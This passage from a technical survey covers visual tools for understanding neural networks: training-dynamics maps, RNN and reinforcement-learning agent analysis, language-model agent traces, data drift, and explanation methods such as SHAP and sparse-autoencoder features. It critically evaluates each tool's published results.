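| Property | What should survive | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbours | Each image's nearest images | Share of the k nearest that the map keeps |
| Boundaries | Each image's nearest boundary points | The same share, for boundary points |
| Inverse projection | The representation, after encoding and decoding | Share of images with the same predicted class afterwards |
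| Time | The position of images whose neighbours stay the same | Correlation between neighbours kept and distance moved |

To preserve the last property, the tool starts each epoch's encoder and decoder from the previous epoch's weights and penalises changes to those weights. The penalty is proportional to the average share of neighbours that images keep from one epoch to the next, so the map can change quickly when the representations do. For a given change in weights, the penalty is nine times as large when images keep 90% of their neighbours as when they keep 10%.

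### Measuring neighbourhood preservation

The formula for the first property is

preservation(k) = (1/N) Σ_i |N_k(x_i) ∩ N_k(y_i)| / k

where N is the number of images, N_k(x_i) is the set of the k nearest neighbours of image i in the original space, and N_k(y_i) is the same set on the map. If a fox's three nearest neighbours are images A, B and C, and its nearest neighbours on the map are A, B and D, it scores 2/3. The measure is the average over all images. A perfect map scores 1, while a random arrangement of 50,000 points with k = 15 would score about 0.0003.

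The score doesn't depend on how far apart the clusters are, so sliding the whole fox cluster across an empty part of the map wouldn't change the score. Flipping one epoch's map wouldn't change it either, so a series of maps can score perfectly at every epoch and still show false movement. This is why the separate measure for time is necessary.

Yang and colleagues tested DeepVisualInsight on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. t-SNE preserved clearly more neighbours on the training images than the other methods, but it can't place new images on an existing map or decode map positions. UMAP preserved neighbours about as well as DeepVisualInsight, but was much worse at preserving boundary neighbours.

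The results for time were closer. For an ideal map the correlation is strongly negative, because images that keep their neighbours should hardly move. These are the values on test images:

| Method | CIFAR-10 | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| UMAP, starting from the previous epoch | −0.448 | −0.578 | −0.613 |
| DeepVisualInsight without the penalty | −0.460 | −0.466 | −0.286 |
| DeepVisualInsight | −0.498 | −0.611 | −0.632 |

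The penalty made a large difference on Fashion-MNIST. But UMAP came close to the full method on all three datasets just by starting from the previous epoch, so much of the continuity may come from the starting point.

On CIFAR-10, training DeepVisualInsight's encoder and decoder took 793 seconds, compared with 208 for t-SNE, 50 for UMAP and less than one for PCA. DeepVisualInsight decoded much faster than UMAP, taking less than a tenth of a second. The paper gives UMAP's decoding time as about 17 seconds in the text and about 1,800 in a table. DeepView, an earlier tool with a coloured background, took about 22 minutes to process 1,000 images, which DeepVisualInsight processed in 20 seconds. These times are from 2022 and are a poor guide to speeds on current hardware.

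### Findings made with DeepVisualInsight

In one case study, Yang and colleagues mislabelled 10% of the CIFAR-10 images and trained a classifier on the resulting dataset. The correctly labelled images moved into the region of their class within a few epochs. The mislabelled ones stayed in the region of their original class until late in training, when some moved to the region of their false label. A user could therefore look for wrong labels among the images that move late, but would still have to inspect them, because unusual images with correct labels may also move late.

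Another example is adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist images altered slightly to fool it. Over three rounds, accuracy on altered images rose from 51.3% to 68.8%, while accuracy on ordinary test images fell from 92.3% to 89.9%. The map tracks one test image and its ten nearest altered images. As the altered images move into the region of their correct class, the test image gradually leaves the region of its own correct class and joins them.

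Yang and colleagues say their display shows "spatio-temporal causality". The accuracy figures confirm that the network became better on one kind of image and worse on the other. The map suggests how this happened for one image, but testing whether the ten altered images caused the test image to move would require retraining the network without them.

### TimeVis and SentryCam

DeepVisualInsight processes the checkpoints in order, taking only the previous one into account each time. TimeVis, which Yang, Lin and colleagues present in *Temporality Spatialization*, instead builds a single graph covering all the checkpoints. Some links connect neighbouring images within an epoch, and others connect an image to itself in neighbouring epochs. One encoder then learns to lay out the whole graph, so every epoch shares the same map. However, TimeVis can't start until training has finished, and it has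 to start again if a checkpoint is added.

*Neural Surveillance* (Yang and Dong, 2024) presents SentryCam, a way to watch the map during training. SentryCam links the current epoch to those 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on epochs earlier, so epoch 20 is linked to epochs 18, 16, 12 and 4. This selection includes recent and distant history, and doubling the length of training adds only one more epoch to it. SentryCam also leaves out some images, as long as the remaining points are dense enough to show the structure.

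Yang and Dong compared the three tools on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Food-101, a set of photographs of 101 dishes. They trained networks for 200 epochs on the first two and fine-tuned pretrained networks for 20 epochs on the third. The table shows the average delay for the ResNet networks between saving a checkpoint and seeing its map. Yang and Dong give no unit, but the figures are presumably in seconds.

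| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Food-101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training time per epoch | 10.6 | 16.0 | 237.6 |
| Delay with SentryCam | 65.7 | 61.3 | 234.6 |
| Delay with TimeVis | 5,083 | 7,180 | 8,889 |
| Delay with DeepVisualInsight | 12,374 | 14,648 | 5,171 |

DeepVisualInsight needed 112.6 per map on CIFAR-10, more than ten times the length of a training epoch, so its backlog kept growing. SentryCam's delay on Food-101 was just under one epoch. Yang and Dong report a delay of 2 to 5 epochs on the other two datasets, but their own averages imply about 6 for CIFAR-10. Since each map there took longer than an epoch, SentryCam presumably skipped some checkpoints. All these times are from 2024 or earlier and are mainly useful for comparing the designs.

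SentryCam usually matched or beat the other two tools at preserving neighbours. It also did well on trustworthiness, a related measure that penalises false neighbours on the map more heavily the farther away they were in the original space. TimeVis was slightly better at showing movement over time, as expected, since it uses every epoch. Yang helped develop all three tools, so these results are not an independent test.

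### Good scores for bad maps

A comparison on Food-101 shows that a measure can mislead. For each image, Yang and Dong ranked the epochs by how close the image's representations were to each other, did the same on the map and correlated the two rankings. DeepVisualInsight scored higher than SentryCam for ResNet-50, even though its map had collapsed into one long, thin cluster with indistinguishable classes.

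The measure compares each image only with itself at other epochs. If every image moves along the same line during training, the epochs can be in the right order for each image even though all the images lie on top of each other. A user would also need a measure of neighbours within each epoch, and should look at the map.

A map can also conflict with the network's predictions. Yang and Dong trained a small network to decide whether MNIST digits were odd or even, using five groups of digits one after another. They were looking for catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier learning as a network learns something new. They concluded from the maps that the network had lost the most detail about the first group. With one training method, however, final accuracy was 94.3% on the first group and only 82.8% on the third. The third group may have been harder from the start, so these figures don't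 measure forgetting either. Recording accuracy on each group after every stage of training would show how much the network had lost.

### Clusters that t-SNE exaggerates

Earlier theoretical work had proved that t-SNE shows clusters when the data contain sufficiently well-separated ones. Bergam and colleagues asked whether the reverse is true, and proved that it isn't. Their measure is the silhouette score, which for each point is

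(b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the average distance to the other points in its cluster and b is the average distance to the nearest other cluster. Values near 1 mean clear separation and values near 0 mean hardly any.

Their proof uses the fact that adding the same constant to every squared distance leaves the t-SNE map unchanged. In the formula for p(j|i), the constant multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor, so it cancels out. In a dataset where all distances are 1 within clusters and 3 between them, the silhouette score is (3 − 1)/3 ≈ 0.67. Adding 100 to each squared distance changes the distances to √101 ≈ 10.05 and √109 ≈ 10.44, and the score falls to 0.04. The clusters are now barely separated, but t-SNE draws the same map.

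An easy way to construct such data is to give each image an extra dimension of its own, in which it has the value √50 and all the others have 0. Any two images then differ in two of these dimensions, which adds 50 + 50 = 100 to their squared distance. Random noise in many dimensions has a similar effect, because it lengthens all the distances by roughly the same amount.

Bergam and colleagues also built an impostor for a real dataset of 2,638 cells. Its clusters were much weaker, but its map was essentially indistinguishable from the original. The impostor kept the order of the distances between cells, so its map was just as accurate about which cells were most alike and was misleading only about how much they differed. Equally clear clusters in maps of a network at epochs 50 and 200 therefore don't show that the network separates the classes equally well at both. Computing the silhouette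 score from the original activations would show whether it does.

t-SNE can also hide clusters that exist. In another experiment, 400 points formed two clusters in 2,000 dimensions, and t-SNE showed both. Adding one point at the centre of the data made both clusters disappear from the map, because the new point became the nearest neighbour of most of the others. A PCA map of the same data hardly changed.

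### Misuse in published work, and the case for exploration

Jeon and colleagues reviewed 136 visual analytics papers to examine how often researchers use these maps for unsuitable tasks. Of these papers, 75 used t-SNE and 31 used UMAP. Most papers chose an appropriate method for tasks that suit t-SNE and UMAP, but far fewer did for tasks that depend on distances or density. About 44% gave no reason for their choice of method. The pattern was similar in papers published after well-known guides to t-SNE and UMAP appeared in 2016 and 2019.

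These figures come from a literature review rather than a computational test. Jeon and colleagues counted a paper as misusing a method if the method didn't suit the paper's task, and didn't check whether the paper's conclusions were wrong. About half the uses of PCA and MDS also counted as misuse, so the problem isn't limited to the two popular methods.

They also interviewed 12 researchers who use projections. Eight had adjusted t-SNE or UMAP settings by hand to get a map that was easier to interpret or looked better, with well-separated groups. Three used UMAP partly because they feared that reviewers would criticise anything else. In 2025, Jeon and colleagues proposed, with some reluctance, that software should choose the projection. The journal version more cautiously recommends automating the tedious parts but leaving the final decision to users, who might otherwise never learn how the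 methods work.

Defenders of t-SNE and UMAP usually say that the methods are for forming hypotheses. Gamage, Cook and colleagues, in *Stop Lying to Me*, accept that non-linear maps often exaggerate random patterns, but argue that a good one concisely summarises data that nobody could otherwise see at once. *On UMAP's true loss function* (2021) recommends testing any insight from UMAP by experiment before believing it. On this view, losing some time to false clusters is acceptable because a real one may lead to a discovery that a table of 512 columns would never have suggested.

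The defence is sound as long as people do the second step. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025), which covers biology, chemistry, physics and business, found that researchers often use projections to confirm hypotheses as well as to explore, in ways that may lead to spurious interpretations. It also found that PCA is much more common in those fields than t-SNE or UMAP, so this practice doesn't depend on non-linear methods.

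Some tools make it easier to check a map's accuracy. *t-viSNE* (Chatzimparmpas, Martins and Kerren, 2020) shows how well each part of a t-SNE map preserves distances and neighbours, and how the settings affect it. Jeon and colleagues advise choosing the settings by a measure that suits the task, rather than by appearance, and then marking the points that the map places badly. DeepVisualInsight's late-moving images are even simpler to check, because a person can open each one and compare it with its label.

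## Behaviour across sequences, agent episodes and deployment

After training, a model's weights usually stay fixed, but its behaviour still varies with its inputs. A recurrent network's response to a word depends on the words before it, an agent's moves affect what it observes next, and a deployed image classifier may receive photographs unlike those it was trained on. Tools for these cases record the model as it runs and plot its behaviour against words, moves or dates instead of epochs.

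### The hidden state of a recurrent network

A recurrent network's memory is a list of numbers, the hidden state, which it updates at each word of a text. Ming, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Hidden Memories of Recurrent Neural Networks*, write the basic update as

h_t = tanh(W h_{t−1} + V x_t)

where x_t is a list of numbers that stands for the current word, h_{t−1} is the hidden state after the previous word, and W and V are learned weights. The function tanh keeps every value between −1 and 1.

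An invented network has a single hidden unit that starts at 0. Its input is 1 for the word "not" and 0 for any other word, and V is 2. If W is 1.5, the unit's values over the words "not very good" are 0.96, 0.89 and 0.87, so the effect of "not" is still strong when the network reaches "good". If W is 0.5, the values are 0.96, 0.45 and 0.22, and most of the effect has gone. Real networks have hundreds of units that also influence each other, so nobody can work out from the weights what each unit stores.

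### Searching for similar passages in LSTMVis

*LSTMVis* (Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2016) finds the hidden units that exceed a threshold in a selected phrase and searches for similar passages. Users can also require these units to be below the threshold just before or after the phrase, which removes units that are high nearly all the time.

The tool then ranks other passages by how many of the selected units are high in them, and breaks ties by favouring passages with fewer other high units. If the user's phrase selects units 12, 31 and 87, a passage with exactly those three comes first, one with those three and unit 140 second, and one with only 12 and 31 third. The user sees the top 50 passages and can colour the words by grammatical type.

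Strobelt and colleagues tried this on a network they had trained only to predict the next word of newspaper text. When they selected the noun phrase "a very marked improvement", all the matches were noun phrases, and when they selected the start of a verb phrase, most were verb phrases. They point out that the tool can't confirm such a hypothesis, so they checked it separately. They computed the set of high units for every noun phrase and verb phrase in an annotated collection and plotted the sets with PCA, which showed a clear separation between the two types.

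This check rules out a lucky choice of phrase, but neither it nor the matches show that these units affect the network's predictions. The network also had 650 units per layer, and Strobelt and colleagues say the line graphs become hard to analyse as a whole above about 500 units.

### Average responses in RNNVis

RNNVis, a tool by Ming and colleagues, begins with an overview of the whole network. It computes each unit's expected response to each word, which is the unit's average change when the network processes that word. If a unit changes by 0.4, 0.2 and 0.3 at three occurrences of "terrible", its expected response is 0.3. The tool groups units and words jointly by these responses. It draws each group of units as a block of small squares and each group of words as a word cloud, and can show about 2,000 units in 20 groups.

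| | LSTMVis | RNNVis |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A phrase chosen by the user | All units and common words |
| Signal | Values of the hidden state | Average change at each word |
| Result | Passages with a similar pattern | Groups of words and the units that respond to them |
| Easy to miss | Patterns the user didn't think to select | Responses that depend on context |

The last row matters because opposite responses cancel out in an average. A unit that rises by 0.5 at "though" in half of the sentences and falls by 0.5 in the others has an expected response of 0. RNNVis therefore also shows the spread of responses and a sentence view. In one network for restaurant reviews, "though" produced a larger shift towards negative sentiment in "I love the food, though the staff is not helpful" than in the same sentence with its halves swapped.

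An expert, who was also a co-author, noticed that strong negative words such as "bad" and "worst" were missing from the same network's word clouds. The training data contained about three positive reviews for every negative one. After the researchers balanced the data and retrained the network, test accuracy rose from 88.6% to 91.9%, and the missing words appeared. Retraining is a much better check than looking at the display again, though the two accuracy figures come from different test sets if the researchers also balanced the test reviews. Counting the labels would also have revealed the imbalance, without any visualisation.

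### Cutting an agent's games into segments with DQNViz

An agent's record contains its own decisions as well as its inputs. Each action affects the next state, the situation the agent observes before it acts again. *DQNViz* (Wang, Gou and colleagues, 2019) studied deep Q-networks, which estimate the total future reward (the q value) of each possible action and normally choose the action with the highest estimate.

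The main example is Breakout, a video game in which a paddle bounces a ball against rows of bricks. The state is the last four screens. The agent can stay still, fire the ball, move right or move left, coded as 0, 1, 2 and 3. Bricks are worth 1, 4 or 7 points, with the most valuable at the top. The agent takes a random action at 5% of steps.

Gou, Yang and Zhang (2019), in *Method, System, and Computer Program Product for Implementing Reinforcement Learning*, a patent application, describe the same analysis in more detail. An "epoch" here is a block of 250,000 training steps followed by 25,000 test steps, and the tool displays the test steps as follows:

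1. It draws each game as a curve of the paddle's position, with colours for actions and bars for rewards and random moves.
2. It cuts the games into segments of, for example, 100 steps.
3. It compares every pair of segments with dynamic time warping, which lets one sequence pause while the other catches up. The positions 1, 2, 3, 3 and 1, 1, 2, 3 differ by 2 in total when compared step by step, but by 0 after warping.
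4. It groups similar segments in a tree. Selecting a branch highlights its segments on the curves, and clicking on a curve replays the video of that moment.

Once users have noticed a pattern, such as "hesitating" or "bouncing", they can search for it in every epoch with a text expression. "Hesitating" means at least five alternations between right and left, possibly with pauses. "Bouncing" means hitting the top rows at least five consecutive times, which happens when the ball gets above the bricks. Bouncing became more frequent as training went on.

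To test whether a well-trained agent still needs random actions, Gou and colleagues switched them off for 25,000 steps. The agent played well for about 1,080 steps, lost a life, and then stayed still for about 15,000 steps. The replay showed no ball on the screen, because the agent had never fired a new one. The team then introduced random actions only when the agent had earned no reward for a while and kept repeating itself. The first version of this rule missed a loop of about 50 steps, so they extended the search for repetition to longer patterns.

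Wang, Gou and colleagues compared this rule with fixed rates of random action, averaging ten runs of 25,000 steps:

| Random actions | Number taken | Games | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| At 5% of steps | 1,269 | 16.6 | 4,199 |
| At 2% of steps | 492 | 9.9 | 3,781 |
| When the agent repeats itself | 503 | 11.4 | 4,899 |

The last two rows give the most informative comparison. The number of random actions was almost the same, but total reward was 30% higher when the rule determined their timing. This supports the explanation that timing matters. However, the researchers had adjusted the rule after watching this kind of agent fail at this game, so it might do less well elsewhere. The test also seems to measure how a trained agent plays, so it doesn't show that the rule helps an agent learn.

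*ReLVis* (Saldanha et al., 2019) criticises DQNViz for being specialised to one environment with a few discrete actions. A robot arm that can move by any amount, for example, has no small set of actions to search.

### Agents with a memory in DRLIVE

Some agents have a recurrent layer on top of a convolutional network, so their actions can depend on screens from much earlier in the game. *Visual Analytics for RNN-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) presents DRLIVE, a visual analytics system for such agents playing Atari games. It summarises long episodes, ranks the recurrent cells by several metrics so that users can examine the most important ones first, and lets users alter the game screens.

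They report that the ranking helps users find cells with an interpretable role, and they evaluated the tool in studies with several deep learning experts. Altering the screen checks a cell's role more directly. If a cell seems to track the ball, and erasing the ball changes the cell's value but erasing a brick does not, the cell probably depends on the ball. The user would still have to change the cell itself to find out whether the agent's moves depend on that cell.

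*DRLViz*, a separate tool with a similar name, gives an example of what such a memory can contain. One element of an agent's hidden state became active when the agent first saw a health pack and stayed active until it picked the pack up. The element seems to act as a reminder of an unfinished task, but this interpretation rests on matching its activation curve to a replay. Hiding the pack or resetting the element halfway through would test the interpretation.

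*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes DRLViz, DQNViz and similar interfaces as debugging aids for experts. It contrasts them with PolicyExplainer, which answers questions such as "Why?" and "Why not?" about an agent's action but requires states made of interpretable features.

### Records of language model agents

A language model agent writes text, calls a tool such as a search engine or a test program, reads the result and continues. The record of its work may contain hundreds of messages, commands and files. An agent that repairs software can write almost any command, whereas an agent playing Breakout has only four actions. A visual tool for software agents therefore first has to divide the record into steps and give each one a category.

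*ReTrace* (2025) visualises the long reasoning texts that some language models write before they answer. A second language model sorts the text into categories from an existing classification of reasoning. One view shows the overall strategy as nested areas, and the other shows the reasoning in its original order on a timeline. *TraceView* (2026) instead asks people to label the actions of program-repair agents and the relations between steps, then draws a graph of thoughts, actions and results. Human labelling is expensive, while automatic labelling can introduce errors that users may mistake for facts about the agent.

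Chronological logs can also obscure how an agent's steps depend on each other. Suppose an agent creates a file at step 2, searches the web at step 3 and edits the file at step 4. The log puts the edit next to the search, but the edit depends on step 2. According to *AgentTrails* (2026), agent records rarely state such dependencies. The paper's prototype reconstructs them from tool-call records and draws a graph of what each step used and produced. It can also join the graphs of several runs, which helps because an agent may do the same task in a different order each time. A language model then summarises the patterns, and a careful user would check the summary against the original steps.

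*Graphectory Viewer* (Jyu, Liu and Jabbarvand, 2026) focuses on comparing many runs of software agents. The tool turns records from different agent systems into graphs grouped by phase of problem-solving. Sankey diagrams, the flow charts also used in InstanceFlow, summarise how agents move between phases, and users can open any node to read the thought, action and result. This lets users compare successful and failed runs.

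Suppose that agents went straight from editing code to testing it in 80% of successful runs and 40% of failed ones. Testing early may help, but agents may also skip tests when the bug is so hard that they never produce a plausible fix. To separate the two explanations, an engineer could restore several runs to the moment after an edit and continue each one with and without a compulsory test, repeating both many times because the agent's choices vary by chance. DQNViz's comparison of random actions is a good model for this, because the researchers drew a rule from the display and then measured what happened when they applied it.

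### Data drift and concept drift

Deployed models often run for months, during which data drift and concept drift can occur. Data drift is a change in the distribution of inputs, p(x), while concept drift is a change in the relation between an input x and its correct answer y, p(y | x).

*Diagnosing Concept Drift with Visual Analytics* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2020) describes two examples of data drift from experts the team consulted. A quality-control program rejected good motherboards because a new batch had a different height, and another model's accuracy fell after someone moved a camera. In the second case, the model itself may not need any change. If the motherboard manufacturer had instead tightened its quality standard, the correct answer for identical motherboards would have changed, which is concept drift.

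Researchers use the terms inconsistently. *A Survey of Visual Analytics Techniques for Machine Learning* defines concept drift roughly as above. Yang, Li and colleagues also count changes in the inputs as concept drift, and their tool, DriftVis, measures only those changes. They chose this approach because it doesn't need correct labels, which are expensive to obtain for new data, and because it can identify the items that cause the drift.

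DriftVis compares training data X with recent data Y by a normalised energy distance:

d = (2A − B − C) / 2A

Here A is the average distance between an item in X and an item in Y, while B and C are the average distances within X and within Y. Suppose the training data X are temperatures of 0 and 2 degrees in winter and 10 and 12 in summer, and the recent data Y are 10 and 12. Then A and B are both 5.5, C is 1 and d is 0.41, although the training data include the same summer temperatures. To avoid this false alarm, DriftVis groups the data into clusters and compares recent items only with training items in the same cluster. The summer days then match exactly and the distance is 0. If a cluster has no training items, DriftVis sets the distance to 1, the maximum.

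A line chart shows this drift score over time. A linked t-SNE map, which restricts the movement of older points, shows where the new data lie, and another display colours the areas that have become more or less crowded. The user can select and label items from a new area and train an additional small model on them, which takes fewer labels than retraining on everything.

In a test on artificial data, DriftVis detected 97.9 of 99 shifts in the mean on time, compared with 75.5 for the best of three other methods. For changes in spread, the figures were 77.5 and 75.7. The data were drawn from Gaussian distributions, which DriftVis also assumes for its clusters, so real data may be harder.

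*ConceptExplorer* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) handles time series from several sources. It shows how prediction models develop over time, recommends periods to examine when the user selects a moment, and compares the concepts from different periods in a correlation matrix. This helps users see whether an old relation has returned, which DriftVis's score doesn't address.

### Separating the two kinds of drift when labels are late

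A display can show inputs and predictions immediately, but accuracy only after the labels arrive. It should plot accuracy by the date of the prediction, so that errors made in March but discovered in June don't look like a problem in June. It should also mark recent dates as incomplete. The first labels to arrive may also be unrepresentative, because customers report some errors faster than others.

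When labels arrive, the user can split them by whether the input resembles the training data. If accuracy has fallen only on unfamiliar inputs, data drift is the more likely cause. If it has fallen on familiar ones too, the correct answers may have changed, which is called concept drift. The user can test for this by taking a few recent inputs that closely match old ones and labelling them under the current rules. Concept drift alone can't change a fixed model's predictions, so a chart of predictions won't reveal it.

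Suppose the animal classifier from the first section receives 1,000 photographs a week, and the number it labels as foxes doubles from 130 to 260. On the test set, the classifier found half of the foxes and labelled 3 of the 80 other animals as foxes. If those rates still hold, the number of real foxes must have risen from 200 to about 481, and about 93% of the photographs labelled as foxes are correct. If there are still 200 foxes and the classifier finds half of them, the other 160 photographs labelled as foxes are mislabelled, and 38% are correct.

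Several observations can distinguish these explanations:

| Observation | Suggests more foxes | Suggests a failing model |
|---|---|---|
| Model version and image processing | Unchanged | Changed when the number doubled |
| Source of the increase | Many cameras | One camera, perhaps moved or replaced |
| Position of the new "foxes" on a map | Among earlier foxes | In a new area, or among earlier cats and dogs |
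| 20 random photographs labelled fox | About 18 or 19 are foxes | About 8 are foxes |
| 100 random photographs labelled cat or dog | About 33 are foxes | About 14 are foxes |
| Separate count by people in the area | More than doubled | Steady |

Checking the fourth row takes only 20 labels, so a person could do it the same day. The sample has to be random, because labelling only the strangest photographs would make the model look worse than it is. If there really are more foxes, DriftVis's score might stay near zero, since the new foxes would match the old ones in their cluster. Its display of crowded areas would show the increase, but someone would still have to open the photographs to see whether they contain foxes.

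## Explanation methods inside the tools and tests of their faithfulness

A user who opens the new "fox" photographs can see which ones contain foxes, but not which part of a photograph led the model to its label. Many visual tools use an explanation method to show this, which places them in the category Alicioglu and Sun call visual-based XAI. The display's reliability is limited by the method's faithfulness, meaning how well the explanation reflects what the model computes.

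| Method | What it computes | Question it answers | Usual display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient attribution | The slope of a class score with respect to each input value | Where would a small change affect the score most? | Heatmap on the image |
| LIME and SHAP | Changes in the output when parts of the input are missing | How much did each part contribute? | Bars, or coloured words and image regions |
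| Learned features | The inputs that activate a unit most | What does this unit respond to? | Image patches or lists of words |
| Similar examples | The training items with the closest representations | Which known cases does the model treat like this one? | A row of examples |
| Counterfactuals | A small edit that changes the prediction | What would have to be different? | The original beside the edited version |

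The choice of display also limits the choice of explanation method. Wan, Gao and colleagues (2025) note in *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* that someone who wants a heatmap for one image from an already trained model has few options beyond attribution and perturbation.

### Gradient attribution

Training computes the slope of the loss with respect to every weight. Gradient attribution uses the same procedure to compute the slope of a class score with respect to every pixel. If making a pixel brighter by 0.01 raises the score for the class "fox" by 0.02, the slope is 2. A tool colours each pixel by the size of its slope, or uses two colours for positive and negative slopes.

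A slope describes only tiny changes. Suppose a score rises from 0 to 1 as an input x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the slope is zero, although setting x to 0 would remove the whole score. A method called integrated gradients deals with this by averaging the slope on the way from a baseline, such as a black image, to the actual input:

attribution = (input − baseline) × average slope between them

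Here the slope is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so the average slope is 0.5 and the attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) describes several other variants. SmoothGrad averages the maps for noisy copies of the image. Guided backpropagation sets negative gradients to zero at every rectifier, which gives crisper pictures. Grad-CAM uses the gradients at the last convolutional layer, so it highlights coarse regions rather than single pixels.

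Comparing gradient-based saliency maps from different epochs can be misleading if the tool computes gradients of the softmax probability instead of the raw score. These gradients shrink as the model becomes more confident, so the map can fade during training even though the model still relies on the same pixels.

### SHAP scores at two checkpoints

LIME and SHAP need only the model's inputs and outputs. LIME creates many versions of an input with random parts missing, runs the model on them and fits a simple linear model to the results, giving more weight to versions close to the original. The coefficients are the scores. SHAP instead uses the Shapley value from game theory:

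φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of features, S runs over every set of features without feature i, and v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are present. The first bracket is the fraction of all feature orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. The score is therefore the average amount that feature i adds to the output across all orders.

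Consider the same input at two checkpoints of an invented model:

| Features present | Output at checkpoint 1 | Output at checkpoint 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| A only | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| B only | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| A and B | 0.9 | 0.9 |

At checkpoint 1, A adds 0.3 if it comes first and 0.6 if it comes after B, so it receives the average, 0.45. B adds 0.2 or 0.5 and receives 0.35. At checkpoint 2, A adds 0.6 or 0.7 and receives 0.65, while B adds 0.1 or 0.2 and receives 0.15. The scores add up to 0.8 both times, the difference between the prediction with both A and B (0.9) and the prediction with neither (0.1). The full prediction is the same at both checkpoints, but A's score has risen and B's has fallen. The model now gives 0.7 instead of 0.4 when B is missing, but a record of predictions on complete inputs would not show this change.

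The scores also lose information. A third model that gives 0.8 with A alone, 0.7 with B alone and 0.9 with both would have the same scores as checkpoint 1. That model gives a high output with either feature, whereas the model at checkpoint 1 needs both. The user has to see the output for each combination of features to tell the two models apart.

Calculating the scores exactly for 20 features takes more than a million model outputs. KernelSHAP, a common version of the method, estimates them from a sample, so small changes in the scores between checkpoints may be noise. The method also has to replace a "missing" feature with some value. If it keeps an applicant's age at 18 but fills in 30 years of work experience from someone else, the model has to score an applicant who can't exist. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists correlated features like these as a known failure of the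 method and asks researchers to say when it may apply.

### Learned features, similar examples and counterfactuals

The inputs that activate a unit most strongly show only the extremes of what it has learned. A unit whose top ten images all show snow may also respond moderately to white dogs.

Tools find similar examples by searching for the training items whose representations are closest to that of the current input. If a mislabelled fox is closest to five dogs in snow, the user has good reason to suspect those five photographs, but closeness does not establish that they caused the error. *LLM Attributor* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) addresses cause more directly with a tool that traces a language model's text back to training data. Retraining the model without the suspected items would test any such explanation directly, but it takes a lot of computation.

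For a refused loan applicant, a counterfactual might be the same application with an extra $500 of monthly income, which the model would approve. Tools differ in which counterfactuals they show. According to *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Visualization to Support Visual Causal Inference* (2024), the What-If Tool shows the nearest counterfactual data point, ViCE shows the minimal edits, and DECE shows counterfactuals for different subsets of the data. A single counterfactual is only part of the explanation because an input usually has several. The same applicant might also be approved after paying off a debt.

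Visual tools have included counterfactuals for text since at least *The Language Interpretability Tool* (2020). The dashboard in *Which Spurious Correlations Impact Reasoning in NLI Models?* (2023) connects them to training. It places each example on a map that shows how likely the model is to predict the correct label and how much its prediction varies across checkpoints.

### Sparse autoencoder features in ConceptViz

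Single units in a language model are hard to label because one unit often responds to several unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a much longer list. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *ConceptViz*, give the calculation as

z = f(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

where x is the list of activations, z is the list of features, x̂ is the reconstruction of x, and f is a rectifier or something similar. Training brings x̂ close to x while keeping most of the values in z at zero. For the phrase "yellow duck", ideally, only a "duck" feature and a "yellow" feature would be active.

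ConceptViz, which the team presented at the IEEE VIS conference in 2025, uses existing autoencoders for Gemma-2-2b, a small language model from Google. They turn the 2,304 activations in each of its 26 layers into 16,384 features, or about 426,000 in total. Another language model has written a short explanation of each feature, based on the texts that activate it most. The user then works through these steps:

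1. The user types a concept, and the tool ranks all features by how similar their explanations are to it. It recommends the layers with the most matches.
2. A UMAP map shows the features of the chosen layer and highlights the matches.
3. For a selected feature, the tool plots sample texts by how strongly they activate the feature and how closely they match its explanation. A text with high activation and a poor match suggests that the explanation is incomplete.
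4. The user enters new text to see which words activate the feature.
5. The user adds a multiple of the feature's direction (its entry in W_dec) to the layer's activations and compares the texts that the model writes. Researchers call this activation steering. It changes the model only temporarily.

The map reflects the explanations rather than the activations, so a feature with a wrong explanation will appear among the wrong neighbours. Users can catch this in the later steps. In one usage scenario, a domain expert selected a feature whose explanation mentioned plants. One of the texts that strongly activated it used "plant" to mean a factory, which suggested that the feature responds partly to the word itself. Strengthening the feature made a text about a garden mention more plants, and suppressing it shifted the text to other subjects.

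In the second scenario, two features responded to superheroes. One also responded to Harry Potter but not to Hercules or Sun Wukong, and the expert concluded that it represents characters from entertainment franchises. That description fits the examples, but with so few names, many others would fit too.

Li and colleagues also ran a study with 12 computer science students who had worked on language models. The participants spent 20 minutes looking for the feature most relevant to negative emotions and another 20 exploring a concept of their own. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average ratings ranged from 4.33 for ease of learning to 4.67 for the workflow and for willingness to use the tool again. The study did not compare ConceptViz with another tool, and its results are ratings and comments, which show that the participants liked ConceptViz but not whether they chose the right features.

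*Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (Marcílio-Jr and Eler, 2026) presents a similar map, Concept Explorer, in which users zoom from broad groups of concepts to small neighbourhoods. Concept Explorer also arranges features by their explanations, so it has the same weakness.

### Interactive counterfactuals for language models

LLM Analyzer, another tool from IEEE VIS 2025, does not need access to activations, so it also works with commercial models. Cheng, Zouhar and colleagues describe it in *Understanding Large Language Model Behaviors through Interactive Counterfactual Generation and Analysis* (2024). The tool analyses the grammar of each sentence and removes words in meaningful groups, because deleting single words often leaves fragments such as "pain in the". In "intense pain in the neck", it can remove "intense" or "in the neck" separately, but removing "pain" removes the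 whole phrase. The user can merge groups or type in replacements.

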